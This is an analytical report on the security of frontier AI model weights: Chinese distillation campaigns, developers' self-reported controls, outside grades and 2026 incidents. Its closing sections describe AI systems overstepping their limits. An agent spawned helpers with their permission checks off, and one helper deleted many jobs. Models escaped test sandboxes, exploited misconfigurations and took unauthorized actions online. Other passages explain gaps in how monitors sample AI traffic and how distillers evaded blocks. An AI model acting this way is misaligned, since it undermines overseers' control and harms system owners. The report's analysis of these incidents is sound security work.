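The NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed account in a joint advisory in September. They accused six companies, the three that Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also said that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

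The agencies also explain how the companies got access despite American developers blocking customers in China. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent questions through cloud providers, through resellers that strip out information about the user, and through a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations". When an American developer blocked one path, software switched automatically to another. The companies also checked the answers for signs that an American developer had deliberately made them worse. MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software work and tried to trick it into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

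Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on the outputs of a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, and several of those American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later that year. DeepSeek may have used them for updated versions of its models, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on their outputs. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released publicly. Several American developers have independently made the main accusation, so these problems do not cast doubt on it, but they are a reason not to rely on every item in the advisory.

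The advisory says the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation campaigns, but does not say it ordered them. It describes the companies' access as a violation of terms of use, whereas Ding's copying was a crime for which he went to prison. A Chinese company that can choose between distillation and copying of the kind Ding did therefore has a good reason to prefer distillation.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, mainly into the spread of Chinese open-weight models through the American economy. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Their findings on distillation rely partly on federal investigations and cite the September advisory, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of that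 advisory. The committees also say that American firms are helping to supply training data for Chinese models. If so, some American capability is reaching China with the consent of American companies.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence against the belief that states regularly steal frontier weights. The six companies spent considerable effort and money to get answers that they could have generated themselves if they had the weights. If Chinese intelligence had stolen Claude Fable 5 and given it to Moonshot, the company would have had little need to question it through the public service. The campaigns therefore suggest that Chinese companies lack the newest American weights. They provide very little evidence about what the Chinese state has, because its intelligence services could have stolen models and kept them for their own operations.

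### Distillation compared with stolen weights

Distillation needs only the model's answers, which the company sells, so isolating the weights or requiring several people to approve access to them does not prevent it. The answers also take up little space and leave as ordinary customer traffic. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

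The September advisory also recommends that American companies look for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, share information with each other and with cloud providers, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could damage a Chinese training run, but they would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

A stolen copy would still be worth more to a rival than distilled answers, for the reasons in the table.

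| | Distillation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models within reach | Only those that customers can query | Any model on the developer's servers, including unreleased ones |
| What the rival obtains | Answers to the questions it thought to ask | The complete model |
| What it must supply | A capable model of its own and chips for training it | Chips for running the model |
| Effect of safeguards | Refusals and filters limit what it can learn | It can remove them |
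| What the owner can do | Close accounts and alter answers | Nothing, once the copy is gone |

A thief could also distill the stolen model more effectively than a customer could. Customers usually see only the words in the model's output. Whoever holds the weights can also see the probability the model gave every other possible word, which makes richer training material. The thief would not pay for each question, and the developer could not close the thief's account or alter the answers.

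*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who stole model weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That seems too high at present, because a theft cannot erase more than the existing lead, and the working estimate of that lead is seven months. An estimate of years would make sense if the lead grew or if an unreleased model were far ahead of anything public.

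The seven-month lead is what remains after distillation, and guarding weights can protect only that. Mahmood thinks the lead might be far larger without distillation. He says Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind since early 2025, and argues that a regular cycle, in which a company distills a new American model and then releases its own, explains this better than independent innovation does. This is plausible, but the pattern alone can't distinguish distillation from other explanations, because Chinese engineers could also stay a steady distance behind by reading published research and working out how new American products were made.

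A recent case suggests that neither guarded weights nor restricted access protects an ability for long. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a Chinese company could not buy access and distill it. In September, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The lead in this ability had lasted about five months. There is no public sign that anyone stole Mythos Preview. Zhipu may have relied on its own research, on other American models that it could query, or on both.

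This is only one area, and American developers have an interest in describing Chinese models as dangerous. But if Chinese companies can repeat it, stealing the weights would save them only a few months of work on models like this one. American defenders could still need those months to repair their software.

### China's response

China denies the accusation of mass distillation. Its embassy called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Distillation is a common technique that American developers also use, and the September advisory calls it legitimate and useful in research. The dispute is over scale, false accounts and evasion of regional blocks.

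The Chinese government has also begun to treat its own AI as a target for theft. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the country's most advanced models. The officials also discussed using the national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April, Chinese regulators stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion.

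According to Mahmood, China has also made DeepSeek researchers hand in their passports, which he describes as hoarding talent. This is also a crude way to protect algorithmic secrets, because a researcher who cannot travel is harder for a foreign company or intelligence service to recruit.

These precautions fit poorly with the Chinese practice of publishing weights, since nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. Beijing could resolve the conflict by letting companies publish their older or smaller models and keep the best ones in China, and the House committees note reports that it has considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. American estimates of the lead depend mostly on models that outsiders can test, so the estimated lead would grow if China stopped releasing its best models, even if the real lead stayed the same.

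## What developers report about their own security

No theft of frontier weights is publicly known, so outsiders cannot judge developers' defenses by their failures. Most public information about these defenses comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has published much more than its competitors, which also gives critics more admissions to quote. A company that publishes very little about its security offers little to criticize, but may well be less secure.

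### The controls behind ASL-3

Anthropic put its ASL-3 Security Standard into force on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this protection. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, so the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold, and it acted as a precaution while testing continued. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes four at some length:

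- Anthropic limits how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the weights.
- An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically.
- Company devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- Changes to the most sensitive code need a cryptographic signature, and some need extra reviewers. Claude helps to review routine changes.

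The limits on outbound data are the control that matters most for protecting weights. Anthropic called its version preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the limits to become strict enough over time that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, which implies they were not yet that strict in May 2025. Anthropic has not published the limit, and the protection depends almost entirely on it. Copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days at one megabyte a second, but less than six hours at 100 megabytes a second.

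A company can be better protected than the stated scope of its security standard suggests. The ASL-3 standard's scope excludes employees who have access to the weights or can request it, but under the approval rule they still need a colleague's approval. That might stop a disgruntled researcher acting alone, but it would not stop two employees working together and might not stop one with a plausible reason for asking.

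In May 2025 Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, barely within the 5–10% it had expected to need. That is 52 people per thousand employees to do all of the company's security work, while the attack that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop involves 100 specialists spending a year on a single target.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it intended to adopt for ASL-3. Many of them recur in the 2025 activation report, including decoy systems that reveal an intruder who touches them (the plan mentioned fake model weights as bait). The report omits others, including clearance levels for access to training techniques and regular sweeps of the company's premises for surveillance equipment, both of which would help to protect algorithmic secrets. Anthropic may have introduced these anyway, since the report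 concentrates on weights and describes only a selection of controls.

These claims have had some outside checking. Anthropic holds several standard security certifications that require audits. Such certifications are good evidence that a company has a security program and follows it, but they do not measure how long the program would withstand Chinese intelligence. Outside auditors also examined the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, which Anthropic did not describe.

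Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. An exception might be a server that a rule does not cover or a team allowed to skip a step. Any large company has some, but a single one involving the weights could be enough for a thief. Anthropic did not disclose how many it had or whether any involved the weights.

### Gaps in the Risk Reports

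In 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular assessments of its models' risks. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists ten controls on weights, including several beyond the four above. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, which shortens the time a thief can use a stolen session. Cloud rules prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the login is valid. These measures work well against a criminal who has stolen a password, but they would do less against an attacker who already controls an approved machine inside the network.

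Anthropic again lists limits on outbound data, this time as "network-level restrictions". RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits. The difference could matter a great deal, because an attacker who takes over the systems that manage a network may be able to raise a limit set in software but not one built into the hardware. Anthropic claimed only that its restrictions make a theft slower and easier to detect.

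The February report also gives a different reason for leaving out state attackers. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic excluded them because a model at this level would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. In February it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Both reasons can be true, but they have different implications for the American lead. A critic worried about China could accept the first as a judgment about weapons and assume that the company was able to do more, whereas the second is an admission that it was not.

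The next edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14, and Axios covered it in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report deals with weight security mainly in an appendix and in one short passage about measures that block dangerous actions. A security blogger's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), goes through the appendix, which again lists ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the company also said it was investing heavily to meet that standard.

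Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies, so attackers have more places to target. Attackers' abilities are improving with the models, and faster than defenses. As developers restrict other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, by verifying customers and making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. This is a good reason to strengthen weight security before the measures against distillation, or at least at the same time.

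Anthropic already has a model that China would want and cannot query. The August report covers an internal model called "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to release. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi) quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its best model available to outside users. Anthropic has thus disclosed that it has a better model than any it sells, and that its security standard does not cover a state trying to steal it. Publishing both facts is commendably honest, though Chinese intelligence had presumably guessed them already.

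The August report describes two incidents that are relevant to theft, although neither was one. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key for querying its models. For about two weeks, they could query Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached any weights. But the case weakens the assumption that outsiders cannot distill a model whose access is restricted. A Chinese developer with the same key could have collected two weeks of answers, although nothing suggests that one did.

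In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI or the helpers, so the company found out from the missing jobs. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm that.

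If an agent had copied files, none would have been missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

Where the monitoring does apply, it often covers only a small sample. It samples 0.2% of the internal traffic in one category, where models use software tools. If an insider used a model for a theft that took 100 suspicious requests, and each was sampled independently, the system would have about an 18% chance of examining at least one. With 1,000 requests, the chance would be 86%. These monitors look mainly for misbehavior by the AI, and Anthropic has separate systems to catch hackers and malicious employees on its servers and devices. But as agents do more of the company's work, an insider who steals is increasingly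 likely to use one.

The August report also has some of the best evidence on any defense, in this case against distillation. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a real improvement in a model's ability at high-risk tasks such as programming, hacking or biology. It shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original. It also has a small model paraphrase the short passages that Fable 5 writes between uses of software tools. To test these defenses, Anthropic trained other models on its own transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced what those models gained in programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic still called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

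No comparable information about weight security is public. Anthropic lists its controls but does not publish how far hired attackers got against them, how long the attack took, or when the company noticed.

### A strong majority of a partly secret list

Anthropic's main plan for improving its security is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. By July 1, 2027, it aims to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements, which together should make its weights and training much harder to compromise. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centers and platform security, because it is building more data centers of its own.

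Readers cannot measure progress toward this goal because "strong majority" does not specify a number and Anthropic has redacted parts of the public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. If the list had 40 items, completing 30 would presumably qualify. The remaining ten could include the hardest and most important ones, since the wording does not require Anthropic to weight items by how much leaving them undone would help a thief. A majority is an odd target given that Anthropic writes that security depends on the weakest link. It is probably a realistic one, though, because a company that promised to complete a long list might choose easier items.

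The goal is also not a firm commitment. Anthropic says its roadmaps may change, although it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. Since April, the company has postponed one security deadline from May to September, decided against a new goal on data retention, and retired a goal on alignment. It had a decent reason for the postponement, which was to free people to work on the general hardening.

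The timing is a greater concern than the wording. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the examples it gives do not include the general hardening, which is due in July. The model that would be most valuable to China could therefore exist several months before that deadline. In November, the company decided to delay its next training run until January, partly to improve security. The delay might narrow this gap but is too short to close it.

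Readers can easily take a report of progress to mean more than it does. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming", which means attacking your own defenses to find weaknesses. Its automated system had matched or beaten the best human attackers in all 24 comparisons. Those attacks were on the filters that stop a model from helping with biological weapons, so the result, though impressive, is no evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

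All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read its unredacted roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This access provides some accountability, since thousands of people could notice if the company quietly dropped an item, but it also gives each of them a list of improvements that the company has yet to make. Anthropic limits its unredacted Risk Reports to a smaller group, and it would make sense to do the same with the security part of the roadmap.

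### OpenAI's reports on Astra

OpenAI publishes less about weight security. The GPT-5 system card, published with the model in August 2025, has one paragraph on the subject, which mentions access controls, limits on outbound data, monitoring and a program against insider threats. These are the right categories, but the paragraph does not describe how strict any of the controls are, so readers cannot tell whether they would stop criminals, let alone a government.

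In its August 2026 post on Astra, OpenAI said it had added security controls in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology. It did not say which attacks the new encryption of Astra's weights protects against. Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk, but an attacker who has taken over the server running the model may still find the weights decrypted in its memory, unless the server uses confidential computing.

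The most informative detail is that OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra, which means this work had been going on under weaker security. OpenAI did not have to publish this unflattering fact. But it did not say what share of the work it paused, how long the weaker security had lasted, or whether the work had put weights at risk.

OpenAI's monitoring seems broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because OpenAI reported monitoring every use of Astra as an agent for risky actions, including during training, whereas Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured its coverage and disclosed the gaps, while OpenAI only announced a policy. OpenAI's monitoring may also have gaps that the company has not found.

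Astra's weights might also be at risk outside OpenAI. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model, and promised to give outside testers "recommended" security controls for the riskiest work. A tester who only queries the model over the internet never holds the weights, so the tester's weak security could let an attacker use Astra but not steal its weights.

### The level each company reports

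Anthropic is the only company in the table that both names the security standard it has reached and describes in detail which attackers that standard does not cover. None of the entries lists a level on RAND's scale that the company says it has reached.

| Company | What it reports about its own security | Attackers it identifies | Level on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 in force since May 2025 | Most non-state attackers; not targeted state operations or insiders with access to weights | Not stated |
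| OpenAI | Controls for High models; stricter ones for Astra | External and internal adversaries, not specified | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly test results for its models | Those in RAND's definitions | Recommends levels, which is not a report of reaching them |
| xAI | Standards sufficient to prevent theft | Motivated non-state attackers | Not stated |
| Amazon | Existing protections in its cloud | Not specified | Not stated |
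| Microsoft | Security aims for high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Not stated |
| Meta | A promise to protect its riskiest models as far as practicable | Not specified | Not stated |

Google DeepMind's level of security is the hardest to determine. Its framework reports on individual models concentrate on whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Readers could easily assume that Google meets the security levels it recommends, because it uses RAND's scale more openly than any other developer. Google may be more secure than the smaller developers, but that is an inference from its size and its decades of experience defending itself against governments.

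xAI makes the boldest claim. In its August 2025 framework it wrote that it had already adopted standards sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. That would roughly correspond to the criminal part of RAND's SL3. xAI supported the claim with almost no detail, so the same sentence would have cost a badly protected company nothing to write.

Amazon relies on cloud protections that include servers designed so that its own staff cannot log in to them. This helps protect the weights from a dishonest data-center employee, but not from a member of the team that trains the model, who has legitimate access to them.

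The cloud matters for Anthropic too, because it offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The ASL-3 standard requires these partners to have equivalent controls, and Anthropic restated this requirement in 2025. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* disputes that the partners have such controls. Either way, a reader who wants to know how safe Claude's weights are needs information about all four companies, and Anthropic can vouch directly only for its own security.

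### How far to trust a self-report

The people who run a company's defenses know more about them than anyone outside it, but they can report only what they have noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, an incorrect setting at Anthropic switched off the filters against biological weapons for all traffic from vendors who supply human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

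The gap opened in the month Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, and it affected safeguards on use, not the security of weights. There is no reason to think the company was insincere in describing those safeguards, but its description was wrong about one large channel for eleven months. Similar mistakes in weight security could last longer, because a successful thief would try not to reveal them.

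Developers' admissions about their security are more believable than their reassurances. Anthropic gains customers by calling itself "highly protected" and probably loses some by conceding that Chinese intelligence could get in. Its remark that no other developer can keep out such attackers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' networks and the remark makes its own shortcoming look normal. The remark is consistent with RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

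California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers another reason to be truthful, since it penalizes materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law may also encourage them to be vague, because an investigator can more easily disprove a specific claim, such as a data limit of one megabyte a second, than a vague one such as "enhanced protections."

The hardest part to assess is what the companies withhold. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction in one of its ten controls and removed an appendix for public safety. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it withheld caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Withholding them is defensible because they could guide a thief. But readers can't tell from the public text whether a caveat is as minor as a few old laptops that lack the approved software or as serious as a data center where the outbound limits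 do not yet work.

A trusted outsider can read the full version of a report and publish a review, as METR (2026) did with an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. The same approach could work for weight security if the reviewers included people who know how intelligence services operate. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi, which recommends that it do so next time.

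Companies could also publish results instead of lists of controls. They could report how many weeks a hired team spent trying to reach the weights, whether it succeeded, how long it went unnoticed, and how many exceptions to the controls remain compared with the previous year. These figures would give a thief very little help if companies fixed the weaknesses before publishing. Readers could use them to see whether security was keeping up with the value of the models.

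## Outside assessments and security failures

Several groups outside the companies publish grades for AI developers. These grades mostly reflect what companies have written, so a good grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company's weights are safe. There is less evidence about what companies do, and it comes mainly from a dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners and a series of failures in 2026.

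### Grades for written policies

The most detailed assessment, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and up to 100% on one it fully met, and firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders had omitted much that their competitors had already promised.

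On security, the researchers scored each framework on whether it states what its protections should achieve and whether it describes the protections themselves. Some companies did well on one and badly on the other. Meta scored 75% for stating a goal but 10% for describing measures. OpenAI scored 40% for its measures but only 10% for its goal, the lowest of the twelve, because it did not say how much security would be enough. On measures, xAI scored zero and Amazon scored highest, at 74%, because it spent nearly three pages on its infrastructure and named the encryption standards.

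G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest for stating a goal, at 90%, though the organization behind the study had helped G42 with its framework. The framework says that even state-sponsored groups should be highly unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights. A critic worried about China would want Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework to say the same.

Scores were much lower for evidence that the measures would work. Amazon got 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25% each for testing theirs, and eight companies got 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check on whether their security was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it.

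The researchers acknowledge that they graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company's score could therefore be much higher or lower than its actual security warranted, depending on what its document promised. They also graded Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, when it still promised to protect the company's most capable models from states.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers more than documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. The index hardly covers weight security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess this because companies rarely disclose how they protect weights.

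The index covers security against theft mainly in one indicator, on how a framework treats risk, which also covers safeguards on use and assurance that models are safe. That is one of four indicators for frameworks, and frameworks are one of six areas. If the reviewers had weighted everything equally, protection against theft would have made up about 1.4% of the overall grade (a third of a quarter of a sixth). They chose their own weights, so the true share is unknown, but it was probably small. None of the index's key recommendations to the nine companies concerns theft. Reviewers did praise Google DeepMind's policy for linking its thresholds to RAND's security levels.

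AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is unusual in giving security its own category, "prep for extreme security". In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 5% in it, Anthropic 3%, and every other company zero. The category counted for 12% of the total, so security contributed less than half a percentage point to Anthropic's overall score of 27%, the highest of any company.

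| Company | December 2025 study, whole framework | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall | AI Lab Watch, extreme security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 3% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 5% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | 0% |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F | 0% |

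The last column is the most relevant to concerns about Chinese espionage, but it is also the oldest. All of these grades predate the failures of summer 2026, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3.

Stein-Perlman's site also published a critique of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It argues that nobody can judge a company's security from principles such as giving each employee only the access they need. The critique recommends that OpenAI state, as Anthropic does, which attackers it plans to stop and which it does not. It also recommends that OpenAI publish results, for example that skilled testers tried a particular attack and failed, and aim at least for the ability to reach SL5 if necessary.

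The critique also faults OpenAI for declining to disclose its past security incidents. Outsiders eventually learned of the 2023 theft from its internal forum and an incident that led Aschenbrenner to raise concerns with the board while he worked there. There may be other incidents. OpenAI does promise in its framework to commission regular independent audits and publish summaries of their findings.

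### No public test of weight security

No outside body appears to have published a direct test of how hard it is to steal a frontier developer's weights, so an outside grade can show that a developer's policy is bad but cannot establish that its security is good.

The evaluators who now work inside the companies may not fill this gap. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations specialize in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally, not in keeping foreign intelligence services out of networks. Someone with METR's access could notice that too many people can reach the weights, but none of the four appears to have published a test of weight security, and the companies' announcements don't clearly assign them that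 work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a plan for METR's next work on security failures, an independent review of the incidents in which the company's models reached outside systems. That review also wouldn't test whether a state could steal model weights. Mahmood's proposal that the NSA stage attacks on developers comes much closer to testing that, because the NSA knows how states steal secrets. The results would probably be secret, but Congress or an auditor could see them.

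### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

A company's weights are only as safe as the servers that hold them, and many of the servers that run Claude belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own security standard. The argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* has five steps:

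1. The ASL-3 standard promises a high level of protection against corporate espionage teams, with no exemption for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude through these companies in many regions, so the weights are presumably in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team would have virtually unlimited physical access to servers holding the weights.
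4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic has itself published a paper on the protections needed to prevent this, and most of them are not standard in data centers.
5. The standard's exclusions do not cover this case. "Insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, and the cloud companies do not fit the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

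Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise and seemed not to be keeping it, which would make the rest of the policy less believable, but he did not call the company's choice reckless.

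Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

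Clinton's first answer was that the protections exist, while the second implies that Anthropic does not need to protect against these people at all. Both could be true, but only the first would reassure someone who wants the weights to be safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, also said that this kind of theft was outside the policy's scope. He read "insider" broadly, as is common in security, to include anyone with authorized access and not just employees. He doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners. His main worry about models at this level was individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to deal with them.

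Habryka objected that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and many people at a cloud company can access such systems. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He said he had asked around but was still not sure why the policy was worded that way.

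This helped Habryka's case, because if only authorized people count as insiders, a data-center technician without authorization is an ordinary attacker the standard is supposed to stop. Karnofsky accepted that such people were in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

The dispute eventually became largely about whether someone at a cloud company with physical access to a server, but no authorization, could get the weights out. One commenter on Habryka's post thought they could not, citing Amazon's servers that shut out its own staff. The security company NCC Group found no gaps in these servers that would undermine Amazon's claims. This finding is the best outside evidence in the exchange, but it concerns only one of the three clouds. Habryka answered that attackers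 with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting past such protections.

An outside team could settle the factual question by trying to steal Claude's weights. In each of the three clouds, the team would need physical access to a server running Claude, plus whatever help a senior executive could arrange. If it failed in all three, Anthropic would have met this part of its standard on either reading of "insider". If it succeeded, compliance would depend on whether the policy excludes people with that level of access and help, which Anthropic could settle by defining "insider". For now, Habryka seems to have the better reading of the policy, but neither side has shown whether the servers could withstand such an attempt.

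Anthropic has since replaced the disputed policy, but the question remains because the company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

The theft Habryka describes would matter little for the American lead over China. If Microsoft stole Claude, the weights would still be in American hands, though there would be another copy to guard. But Chinese intelligence could recruit or threaten a technician at a cloud company, just as it could an Anthropic employee. The theft would be harder without an executive to help cover it up, but there are many technicians to choose from. Anthropic's standard does not cover this attack, because a state would be behind it.

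A wide exclusion for insiders could also weaken protection against ordinary criminals. Another comment in the thread points out that criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, which the insider may not know about. If many technical employees can reach systems that process weights, Anthropic has to be good at stopping the misuse of their accounts, whether or not it counts the employees as a threat.

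A commenter in the thread also argues that poor security may be good for the world. Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the commenter says that the prospect of theft discourages racing, and adds that governments could use stolen weights to check whether a secretive company had built something dangerous. The commenter calls this a terrible substitute for proper audits but doubts that anything better will arrive soon. The argument is not convincing, especially to anyone who wants to preserve the American lead, because a thief who takes a model to inspect it can also use it.

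### Models that got out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, models from two developers reached real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, and on July 30 it reported three in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests.

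The failures differed in kind. OpenAI's models found a way out of a closed test environment. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. The British institute had given the model internet access on purpose, but the model went beyond what it was allowed to do.

| Case in 2026 | What failed | Were weights exposed? |
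|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | The isolation of a test environment | None reported |
| Three Anthropic cases, reported July 30 | An outside tester's settings; the models' judgment | None reported |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported August 4 | The model's judgment; limits on what it could do online | None reported |
| Contractors using Mythos Preview, April | Control of a key for querying models | No |
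| Mistral AI, May | Protection of source code | None reported; hackers took code |

When a model reaches the internet from a test, its weights normally stay on the servers that run it. Anthropic's current rules for outside testers allow the test environment to connect only to the service through which they query the model, and those servers sit behind that service. An escaped model can do harm elsewhere, but it would also have to break into the servers to steal its own weights.

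Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July cases. That is fair for the weights, but Anthropic also calls the incidents a failure of operational security, and two details are worrying for anyone who relies on its defenses against theft. The tests depended largely on one layer of protection, the environment's settings, which were wrong. Anthropic also found the cases only after another company's disclosure led it to look. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A thief would also need an open, unnoticed outbound connection to remove weights, although the systems that hold the weights have more layers of protection.

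After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cyber tests and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out to reach off-limits outside systems. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these compromised anything outside the test environment.

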